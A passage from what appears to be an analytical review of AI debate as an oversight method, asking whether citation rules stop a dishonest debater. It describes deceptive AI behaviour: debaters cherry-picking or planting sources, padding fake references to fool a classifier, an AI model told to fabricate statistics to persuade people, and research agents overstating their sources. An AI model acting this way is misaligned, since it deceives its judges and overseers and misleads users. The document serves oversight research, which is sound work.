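*r* is 1 if an article deals with the main subjects of the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* runs from 0 to 6 and counts how many standard parts of a scientific paper the article contains, such as an experimental setup and a statement of limitations. The verdict *v* is 1 if the article supports the claim and −1 if it refutes it. If σ is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, the system accepts the majority verdict without a debate. Otherwise, one debater argues from the supporting articles and another from the refuting ones, for up to five rounds.

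Adding the debate raised the F1 score, averaged over true and false claims, from 74.3 to 82.4 on one collection of health claims and from 78.3 to 81.4 on another. On a third, it lowered the score from 85.5 to 83.1. Each score is the best of three runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

The way this system prepares evidence could help the dishonest debater. Suppose all ten articles are relevant and have equal weight, and eight support the claim while two refute it. Then σ is 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the claim goes to debate. The system gives both sides the same number of articles, so each gets two. The judge sees only the debaters' statements and cannot tell that the original count was eight to two. Premise 4 therefore fails before the debate starts, even if every citation is accurate.

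### Debaters that want to agree

Tool-MAD and MAD-Fact show that looking things up makes a group of AI agents more accurate. The agents in these two systems have no reason to deceive anyone, and their errors come mostly from missing information that a good search can supply. The results therefore don't establish that sources would also hold back a dishonest debater.

The prompt that debaters in Tool-MAD use to choose a query includes the line "our goal is to reach a consensus with an accurate answer". A debater that finds evidence against its position can change its mind, but a dishonest debater has to keep its position, so it would leave the evidence out and search again for something more useful. The freedom to rewrite queries, which helped to settle the claim about Mel Ott, would also help a dishonest debater with that search.

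Tool-MAD's safeguard against unsupported answers has the same limitation. An AI model breaks each answer into statements and counts how many follow from the documents the debater retrieved. If four out of five do, the answer scores 0.8 for faithfulness, which is above the required 0.7. This catches a debater that departs from its documents, but it would not catch one that accurately follows a bad document. For example, a debater could get a perfect score for arguing that cotton masks are as good as surgical ones if it relied on the product page of the imaginary Maple Lane Masks.

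Agreement is a poor sign that the agents are right. Ning and colleagues found that stopping the jurors as soon as they agreed did worse overall than letting them continue, mainly because jurors who agreed on a wrong answer in the first round had no chance to correct it. In the AI panels studied in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round, so the votes could no longer be used to identify which decisions were wrong. Debate between opposed sides at least keeps the disagreement visible to the judge.

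These systems don't yield a deceptive win rate either, because nobody is assigned to defend the false answer, and a wrong result may only mean that the system returned a verdict of insufficient evidence.

### Opposed debaters with checked citations

*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines opposed debaters with automatic citation checks to decide whether a YouTube video is a scam. A prosecutor always argues that it is and a defender that it isn't, so one of them is always wrong. They cite the video's title, description, speech transcript or individual frames. A program checks that quoted words occur in the source named and that cited frames exist, then passes the results to the judge. All the evidence comes from one video, which the judge can also examine, so these debates are more like debates about a short story than debates that draw on the whole web.

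Wang and colleagues also wrote misleading arguments out of genuine evidence and measured how many correct verdicts they overturned. Judges saw either the misleading side's opening alone or openings and rebuttals from both sides. Hearing both sides cut the share of overturned verdicts from 57.6% to 10.5% for GLM-4.1V, a small open model, and from 8.4% to 1.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Stronger judges had little to gain, and the share for Claude Opus 5.5 rose slightly, from 0.8% to 1.6%. As in Rahman and colleagues' result, an opponent protects a judge who is easy to mislead.

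Wang and colleagues compared debate with one-sided argument and with no argument, but they too checked citations under the same rule in every version. In the two debates they present as examples, all 25 citations passed the check, including those from the side that was wrong.

Human judges sided with the dishonest debater less often in Rahman and colleagues' debates than in Carro and colleagues' citation-free debates, but they also improved less, by seven points compared with 16. The two studies differ in so many other ways that neither comparison is much use for judging the effect of citations.

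None of these studies ran the same adversarial debate with and without a citation requirement. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but the tests of retrieval in the fact-checking systems are no substitute for it. When Jeong and colleagues took away the retrieval tools, they took away the information as well, and a debater that has read nothing argues worse whether or not it has to cite. To isolate the rule, one would give the debaters the same pages every time and vary only what they have to show the judge:

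- arguments without sources
- arguments with citations that the judge can't open
- arguments with citations that the judge can open

Rahman and colleagues' debates already provide the second version. Comparing the second version with the first would show whether citations make a dishonest debater more convincing when nobody can check them, as Nakano and colleagues feared. Comparing it with the third would show how much difference access to the sources makes. At about eleven minutes a session, another 448 debates would take the judges about 82 hours in total, a small amount of time for an answer to the main question.

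## Citations that are invented or do not support the claim

Giving a judge access to the sources helps only if the judge, or a tool working for the judge, can tell bad citations from good ones. A good citation passes four tests:

1. Existence: is there such a source?
2. Quotation: does the quoted passage appear in it?
3. Support: does the passage support the claim?
4. Context: does it still support the claim once one has read the text around it?

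A program can check whether a cited source exists with almost no human help, by looking up its title in a scholarly database or requesting its web address. The invented paper by Harlow and Pettit would fail this check immediately. Some cases require judgment, such as when a debater gets two words of a real title wrong, or when a page was online last year but has since disappeared.

For the quotation test, word-for-word matching works on web sources as it does on a story if the program can get the text, but often it can't. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) compared seven AI research agents and found that 37% of the real papers they cited were closed or behind a paywall. The program also has nothing to match when a debater paraphrases a source.

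The support test requires a person or an AI model to read the cited passage and compare it with the claim. The misattributed citation to Zeilinger and colleagues' mask review would pass the existence test, and it would also pass the quotation test if the debater quoted the review accurately. Careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a passage supports a claim well enough.

The context test repeats that comparison with the rest of the source in view. The quotation from Tomkins and colleagues about cotton masks fails this test. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) automated part of it by asking an AI model whether a whole document supported a snippet that a research system had cut out of it. In the two systems they tested this way, 3.8% and 6.4% of the snippets failed, although neither system had a reason to mislead.

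### How often models invent sources

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten AI models for references on topics in four academic fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. A program scored each citation from 0 to 100 by how closely its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. By this standard, the share of fabricated citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

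These rates are almost certainly too high. Of the citations counted as fabricated, 58% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another AI model search the web for 75 citations from that band, and 71 were real. Counting the whole band as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Most of the rest are garbled versions of real titles. Only 6% of the supposed fabrications, or about 2.5% of all the citations, resembled no known publication. In a debate, an automatic lookup with a strict threshold would therefore flag many honest debaters for inventing papers they had only misremembered.

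Naser also had the models explain the same topics, with instructions not to cite specific papers. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that models invent citations because people ask for them. But the result mainly shows that the models followed the instructions. It doesn't show how often they would cite papers, or invent them, with no instruction about citations.

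Still, a demand for citations can produce false ones. The audit's prompts asked for at least eight papers and also told the models to name only papers they were confident existed. A model that can recall only five has to break one of these instructions. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest rates by the strict standard, and they also cited the least, with about 3,300 and 3,600 citations compared with 6,800 to 9,000 for each of the others. Bowman's chemist would face much the same problem if every claim had to have a source. It would be better to let debaters leave a claim uncited and have the judge give it less weight.

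Models invented more citations when Naser asked for recent work (74.1% by the strict standard) than for seminal work (55.0%). Both rates are well above the overall 42%, presumably because the total also includes prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from.

Agreement between models is a good sign that a reference exists. Titles named by only one model matched a database record 16.5% of the time, while those named by two matched 87.4% of the time and those named by three or more matched 95.6%. Naser attributes this to real titles recurring across answers while invented ones vary. Part of the increase may come from the prompts that supplied a list of real papers, since models choosing from the same list will agree and be right.

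Using agreement to check debaters' citations favors famous papers. The real papers that the models cited typically had hundreds of citations, several times the usual number for their fields. An honest debater who cited an obscure but decisive study would look suspicious, whereas a database lookup would confirm that the study exists. Agreement is also no evidence that the paper supports the claim.

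Naser also trained a classifier to detect fabricated references from their text alone. Given one real and one fabricated citation, it ranks the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. It relies partly on the author list, because fabricated references list fewer authors and rarely include "et al." A debater who knew this could make a fabricated reference look less suspicious to the classifier by adding a few names.

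### How far retrieval removes the problem

The models in Naser's audit answered from memory. A debater that searches the web can copy the reference from the page it finds, so it should have little need to invent one.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, although an ordinary Google search returned every article among its first three results. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. The center ran each query once, and all of these tools are now long out of date.

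*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open, depending on the model. The paper used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate invented addresses from pages that had gone offline. Between 3% and 13% of all the addresses had no record there and probably never existed, though the archive misses some real pages. Agents that search in many steps and write long reports invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that search once.

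Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that reports whether a web address works, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had just flagged.

The tool could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits or had a paywall. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A rule that treated every link a program can't open as invented would mostly flag genuine citations.

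By 2026, some research agents had stopped inventing sources in at least one test. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus* had seven agents each search five times for papers from before 2005 on how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Five agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no citations. The test covered one narrow topic, and even the best agent missed about half of the papers on the experts' list. A debater could still make up a source on purpose. But if honest debaters with good search tools rarely invent sources, a confirmed invention becomes stronger evidence of dishonesty.

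People who use AI writing tools still leave invented references in their papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers to real publications. Some references fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a misread title, so they counted only the increase over the rate before these tools became common. By August 2025, the increase ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints on bioRxiv to 1.91% in social science papers on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, the four collections they studied gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

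These rates are far below Naser's, probably because researchers find most of their references themselves and discard some of the bad ones. Reviewers caught few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the non-existent references remained. They think real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented references and harder to find.

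Checking whether a cited work exists may become less reliable. Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that nobody wrote, because it creates an entry for a work when other papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as valid if several papers cited it, so their check would accept some invented works, and so would a debate judge's.

### What invented statistics do to people's opinions

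In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had an AI model use made-up evidence in debates with people. Each of 33 participants gave an opinion on six topics, such as whether space tourism should be limited until safety rules are developed. In four of the six sessions, participants debated GPT-4o-mini, which took the opposite side, and in the other two they read a short argument. In one kind of debate, the researchers told the model to use realistic statistics with sources, and to fabricate them if no real ones existed.

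| Session | Share of participants who moved toward the argument |
|---|---|
| Debate, no special instructions | 42.7% |
| Debate with statistics, invented if necessary | 43.5% |
| Debate personalized to the participant | 34.0% |
| Debate with both, planned by three AI agents | 51.0% |
| Written argument by a person | 32.1% |
| Written argument by the model | 45.9% |

Invented statistics alone made almost no difference. Timm and colleagues suggest that the model often used statistics its opponent didn't care about. For instance, it gave one supporter of climate reporting rules statistics on how much those rules would cost companies. The mixed approach did best, but it combined the statistics with personal information and a private planning discussion, so there is no way to tell which of them helped.

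Each percentage has a margin of error of plus or minus 16 or 17 points, so the results are consistent with fabrication having a large effect or none. The participants were also arguing about policy, where there was often no correct answer to be talked out of, and there was no honest debater to challenge the numbers. The study is therefore weak evidence either way on whether invented citations win debates.

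### Citation precision and recall

Researchers use citation recall and citation precision to measure how well citations support claims. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose the dishonest debater makes four claims about masks:

- Well-fitted cotton masks with two layers stop about half of the particles. The cited study supports this.
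- A surgical mask loses its advantage if it gapes at the face. The cited review supports this.
- Cloth filters as well as surgical masks even when both fit. The debater cites the same review, which concludes the opposite.
- Hospital tests have confirmed that the two perform alike. There is no citation.

Two of the four claims have the support they need, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations are good, so precision is 67%. The debater could raise precision to 100% by deleting the bad citation and keeping the claim, but recall would stay at 50%. Recall is therefore the better guard against uncited lies. Neither number measures how much each claim matters, though a single claim may decide the debate.

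The definitions also vary in strictness. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, counts a citation toward precision if the source supports some key points of the statement, and the only other option is that the two are almost unrelated. The review cited for the third claim is about the right subject, so a lenient grader might well accept it.

### How often the source supports the claim

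Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links, then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. A selection of their results:

| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
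| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A judge who only clicked on the links to see whether they led somewhere sensible would approve of nearly all of them.

The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers' program attached it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model might not have meant it to cover. An AI model then decided whether the cited page supported each sentence, and counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand to calibrate it.

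Their comparison of search depth is less exposed to this problem because they used the same method throughout. As they raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. At both ends of the range, nearly all the links opened and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when combining many sources. In a debate, requiring more sources could therefore make each citation less reliable.

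Hirsch and colleagues traced where such errors arise in three open-source research systems. In each, one AI agent searches, another takes notes and a third writes the report, so a fact may pass through several agents before it reaches the reader. Agents that summarized a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences tested. When one system's search agent summarized all the documents it had found for a query at once, it made mistakes in 62%.

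In AI-Q, Nvidia's research system, the agent that wrote the final report caused 85% of the errors in it. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its notes did not support. The rest were problems with the citations, such as a true claim that had lost its source or kept only one of the two it needed. An honest debater built like this would often give the judge bad citations for true claims.

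Newer models still have trouble with the context test. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often reports overstate what their sources show. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. One report concluded that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data, but its sources showed only that the method reduces the problem.

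On the largest of four question sets, the judge gave 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions a score of 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially overstated. The share was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Individual scores are debatable. Two people who rated 73 conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement.

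One cause is that the models rarely open the documents they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents in its citations and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on excerpts in the search results, which may leave out qualifications. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone reduced overstatement much less. A citation requirement might therefore work better if debaters also had to open their sources before citing them.

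### AI models as citation checkers

A person can't compare every citation with its source in a long debate, so an AI model will have to do much of the checking. This need not be expensive. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) cites small specialized checkers that match large models at judging whether a source supports a claim, at a fraction of the price. Accuracy is more of a problem. Hirsch and colleagues compared their automatic checker with human annotators on 50 sentences, and it chose the same label for 76% of them. The possible labels included an unsupported claim, a missing citation and no error.

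One possible remedy is to have several AI models discuss each case. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that judged whether a text supported a claim. One agent acted as a skeptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as a subject expert. Each agent gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and gave a second verdict. A fixed rule then combined the votes.

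Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below to 8.5 points above that of a single GPT-5 mini. Ji points out that the single judge was a different model, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the discussion. Other results suggest that the discussion contributed little. The agents' second arguments were mostly similar to earlier ones, and the advocate and the expert tended to make the same mistakes. All three agents were copies of one model reading the same text, so they had no new evidence to offer each other.

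For a citation requirement, the panel's two kinds of error matter more than its overall accuracy. Ji reports how often it accepted supported claims. Since half of the claims in each benchmark were supported, the accuracy figures also reveal how often it rejected unsupported ones:

| Benchmark | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 87% | 79% |
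| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 80% | 82% |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | 77% | 55% |
| VitaminC (claims with subtle edits) | 76% | 94% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 63% | 91% |
| Four WiCE claims joined together | 4% | 97% |

The panel did not accept 37% of the scientific claims that the evidence supported, and a debate about masks would involve claims of this kind. In the last row it accepted almost nothing, so debaters would benefit from citing sources for one claim at a time.

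Rewriting the agents' instructions helped only slightly. The panel got 49 of the 120 test cases wrong with every version of the instructions, and 40 of those were supported claims that it rejected. Even when the agents were at least 90% confident, they were right only about 58% of the time.

### What should follow from a flag

Suppose a checker catches 90% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Ji's panel did not reach both figures on any benchmark. An honest debater cites ten sources, all of them sound. If the checker's errors are independent of one another, the chance that it flags at least one is

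1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so the honest debater has to answer a false accusation in about 65% of debates. At the panel's error rate on scientific claims, it would be 99%.

Suppose the dishonest debater cites nine sound sources and one bad one, and uses the bad one for the claim that matters. The table shows how often each side would lose under a rule that punishes a debater for a certain number of flags.

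| Flags needed to lose | Honest debater loses | Dishonest debater loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 96% |
| 2 | 26% | 57% |
| 3 | 7% | 21% |

If a single flagged citation is enough to lose, both debaters lose in about 63% of debates, and the rule can't pick a winner in those cases. Requiring more flags protects the honest debater, but it also protects a dishonest one who needs only one lie to win. A flag is also not strong evidence by itself, because if one citation in 20 is bad, only about a third of this checker's flags are correct.

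Someone should therefore check the source before a flag counts against the debater. If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the chance that an honest debater is wrongly penalized for any of ten sound citations falls from 65% to just under 10%. But the two checks together catch only 81% of bad citations, down from 90%. The mistakes won't be independent if the second checker is another copy of the same model, as the overlapping errors in Ji's panel show. The second check should come from a different model, a person, or the opponent, who has every reason to find the passage that contradicts the claim.

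When the second check confirms the problem, the penalty can depend on which test the citation failed. A debater with a working search tool has little excuse for citing a paper that never existed, so losing the debate seems fair once someone has ruled out a dead link or a garbled title. Honest systems often make claims that go beyond their sources, so the honest side would lose many debates if overstatement carried the same penalty. It makes more sense for the judge to disregard an overstated claim unless the debater can find better support for it. This favors honest debaters, who can often find a good source, because a dishonest debater has to find a real source for something false. Disregarding the claim may not be enough, though, to deter a debater who expects few checks.

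## Real sources that are unreliable or planted

A dishonest debater who is allowed to cite only real sources has to find one that supports a falsehood, and the web has many such sources. For example, the product page of Maple Lane Masks, the imaginary shop with no measurements, passes all four citation tests but is still poor evidence.

### How a real source can be wrong

Some sources contain honest mistakes. A laboratory might test how well a mask filters without noticing that air leaks around the edge of the test rig. Other sources go out of date. In March 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not recommend masks for people who were well, but in April it recommended cloth ones. A debater could still quote the March advice accurately today.

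Partisan and commercial authors want readers to reach a particular conclusion. That is a reason to discount what they write but not to ignore it, because the company that makes a mask may also have the best measurements of it.

A growing share of pages have no human author. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the pages these systems cited through a detector of AI-written text, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. Such pages can be accurate, and detectors make mistakes, so 16% is not the share of bad sources. But machine-written pages are a concern in a debate because they may draw only on other pages while reading like original work.

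Finally, some people publish pages to change what AI systems tell their users. Much of this is ordinary marketing, which companies sell as "generative engine optimization", but propagandists can do it too. A planted page doesn't disclose its purpose, and it can work even if no human reads it.

### Evidence that survives a careful reading

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, measured how far convincing but fabricated evidence can sway an AI model. They had GPT-4.1 turn genuine news articles from eight fields into 4,800 false claims. The easy claims plainly contradict the facts, while the hard ones stay close to the original article but change its conclusion by shifting its logic or dropping some context.

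GPT-4.1 then produced supporting evidence, such as statements by supposed experts, by playing three roles. A planner wrote a draft, a reviewer looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a refiner rewrote the draft to remove them. The review and rewrite could repeat several times.

The models under test rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are some of the average ratings for the hard claims:

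| Model | No evidence | First draft of evidence | After three rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

When the models had to classify the hard claims as true or false, the refined evidence cut their accuracy by 43.8% to 82.5% of its original level. GPT-5 was no safer than much weaker models, and Qwen-turbo did worse with reasoning switched on. A single piece of refined evidence raised GPT-5's belief in false claims by 85.4%. But the first drafts made GPT-5 slightly more skeptical, so poorly made fake evidence can hurt the debater who cites it.

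The researchers also recruited human experts, who judged 89.5% of the refined evidence credible. A judge may therefore reach the wrong verdict even after reading a whole source, because nothing on the page shows that the evidence is fabricated.

The models saw evidence for only one side, so the experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate, and some increase in belief is reasonable. All the claims were false, so the results can't show whether the models would have trusted genuine evidence more.

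The same gap affects the remedy Wan and colleagues propose, in which a second model reads the evidence first and adds a warning about its intent. GPT-5's average rating of the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with warnings written by GPT-4.1, but only to 3.37 with warnings written by GPT-5. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabrications, which may have helped it recognize them. In a feasibility test, GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated items as supporting the claim, but it would presumably classify genuine evidence the same way. Both debaters cite sources to persuade, so a warning about persuasive intent could easily discredit the honest debater too.

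A single misleading document can lead an AI research agent to a false conclusion even when the agent has access to other sources. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added one such document to the material available to research agents, including Gemini Deep Research. The agents' reports then endorsed the false conclusion 54.7% of the time on average, whereas they never did so without the document. Yet models that examined the documents separately consistently classified them as misleading. *DRNoise* (2026) found similar failures in agents that had already retrieved the evidence needed to refute the false document. Neither study gave the agent an opponent who could point to that evidence.

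### Whether AI judges weigh credibility

An AI judge could protect itself from unreliable sources by giving them less weight, but early results were discouraging. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models two paragraphs with opposite answers to a controversial question and recorded which one they followed. The models favored the paragraph more relevant to the question and largely ignored features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. The models' answers about which paragraphs they found persuasive poorly predicted which ones they followed.

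That experiment looked at what a text contained, not who published it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the publisher. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, attributed to fictional sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users.

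Models also respond to well-known sources' names, sometimes too much. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models strongly favored certain outlets, and telling them to disregard the source mostly didn't work.

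A source's track record is better evidence than its name, and here models differ enormously. In an experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and those records are a fair guide. The second source is then no better than a coin toss, and the probability that the first is right is

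(7/8 × 1/2) / (7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 7/8

A judge should side with the first source, and should switch sides if the two records are swapped. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the swap changed each model's choices:

| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Change in choices when the records are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
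| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Qwen3.8-27B could almost always identify which source had the better record, but this made no difference to its choices. Anyone choosing an AI judge for a debate should therefore test how information about reliability affects the judge's choices, because asking it which source is more reliable reveals very little.

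Models can fail in the same way when the flaw is inside the source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of some quantity, such as how many customers a company keeps. One source backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, a margin of error dozens of times too narrow for its sample size. The models spotted this particular error at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the statement alone, but hardly took it into account when they had to combine all four sources. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 67% of the way from the other sources' estimate toward that source's when its statistics were impossible, and 68% when they were valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once noted in its reasoning that the range was suspiciously tight, but still gave the source significant weight.

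Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. They conclude that it produced blanket skepticism, since models that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. GPT-5.4 did a little better than that, as the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26 and that of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. But a real judge wouldn't know in advance which errors to expect, and for three of the six models the checklist didn't noticeably reduce reliance on the impossible statistics.

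These results suggest having a separate checker examine each source alone before the judge sees them together. The checker should have to name a specific flaw. All six models criticized every statement they reviewed alone, including the valid ones, so a general complaint is not evidence that a source is unreliable.

### Planted pages in AI answers

In 2024, several chatbots described an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had invented it to show students where AI models get their information. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls describing the condition in blog posts and in papers posted online without peer review. The hoax text stated that it was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship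 Enterprise. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot still called the condition "relatively rare" and Google's Gemini explained its cause.

A peer-reviewed article later cited the hoax as if the condition were real. Anyone who opened the original would have seen that it was a joke, but a dishonest debater could now cite the article, which is far more respectable and has no such clues.

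Search engines and chatbots sometimes repeat a claim planted on a single web page. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing an article on a little-visited personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

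Researchers at the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization that the EU and the US have sanctioned as a Russian influence operation. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Some of the models were small or older, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI says it has since retired.

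Earlier figures vary widely. The company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes that audit for including in that 33% some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation, and for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. In its own test of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. Different definitions of failure explain some of the gap, and different questions explain much of the rest.

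### Where falsehoods have more pages

The case for a citation requirement assumes that the available evidence favors the truth. On well-covered subjects it probably does, as Rahman and colleagues' search for COVID-19 pages suggested. But *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, and almost all of them responded to very specific questions about details that mainstream outlets had never covered. The paper attributes this to "data voids", topics on which reputable sources are scarce and a search returns whatever exists.

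In the extreme case, someone invents a disease or a product, and every page about it is false at first because nobody else has heard of it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes a fake fitness tracker that chatbots began to recommend within hours. Some were still recommending it a day after the fraud became public.

On other subjects, one interested party writes most of the web pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) gives the example of Russian claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which few other sources cover. This also happens innocently with products. If Maple Lane Masks were a real shop, its own website might be the only one to mention how its masks perform.

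When an opponent cites an unreliable or planted source, an honest debater often has to answer that no good evidence exists, and there is no page to cite for that. A judge who counts citations will see one side with a source and the other without. The debate's rules should therefore let a debater attack a source without producing a rival one, and let the judge find that neither side has proved its case.

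Search tools may also have a worse selection of pages to draw on than people do. Allaham and Diakopoulos point to research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI search products are less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block its AI crawler. An AI debater could therefore be unable to retrieve evidence for the truth, even if the truth is better documented on the web as a whole.

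### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to restrict which sites debaters may cite. A list of banned sites is easy to make and excludes little of value, but it always lags behind new sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the Pravda network alone had about 150 sites, and its operators can add more. DFRLab also points out that blocking a site during search does not remove false content that a model has already absorbed in training. A debater with such a model might treat the falsehood as true and search for a permitted page that supports it.

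A list of approved sites automatically keeps out new and unknown ones, but also many good ones. It would exclude a hospital engineer's careful measurements on a personal website and admit outdated official advice. In March 2020, a debater arguing that the public should wear cloth masks would have lost badly under a rule that allowed only American health agencies' websites. In their ethics statement, Schuster and colleagues say that trust in institutions is usually justified, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official view that drowns them out.

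A better rule would allow sources that are not on the list but require more evidence for them. A debater who cites an unknown site could have to show where its data came from and how it was measured. The engineer could meet that condition, but Maple Lane Masks could not. Evidence like that in *The Facade of Truth* could still pass, because measurements can be invented too, so the judge would also need confirmation from elsewhere for decisive claims.

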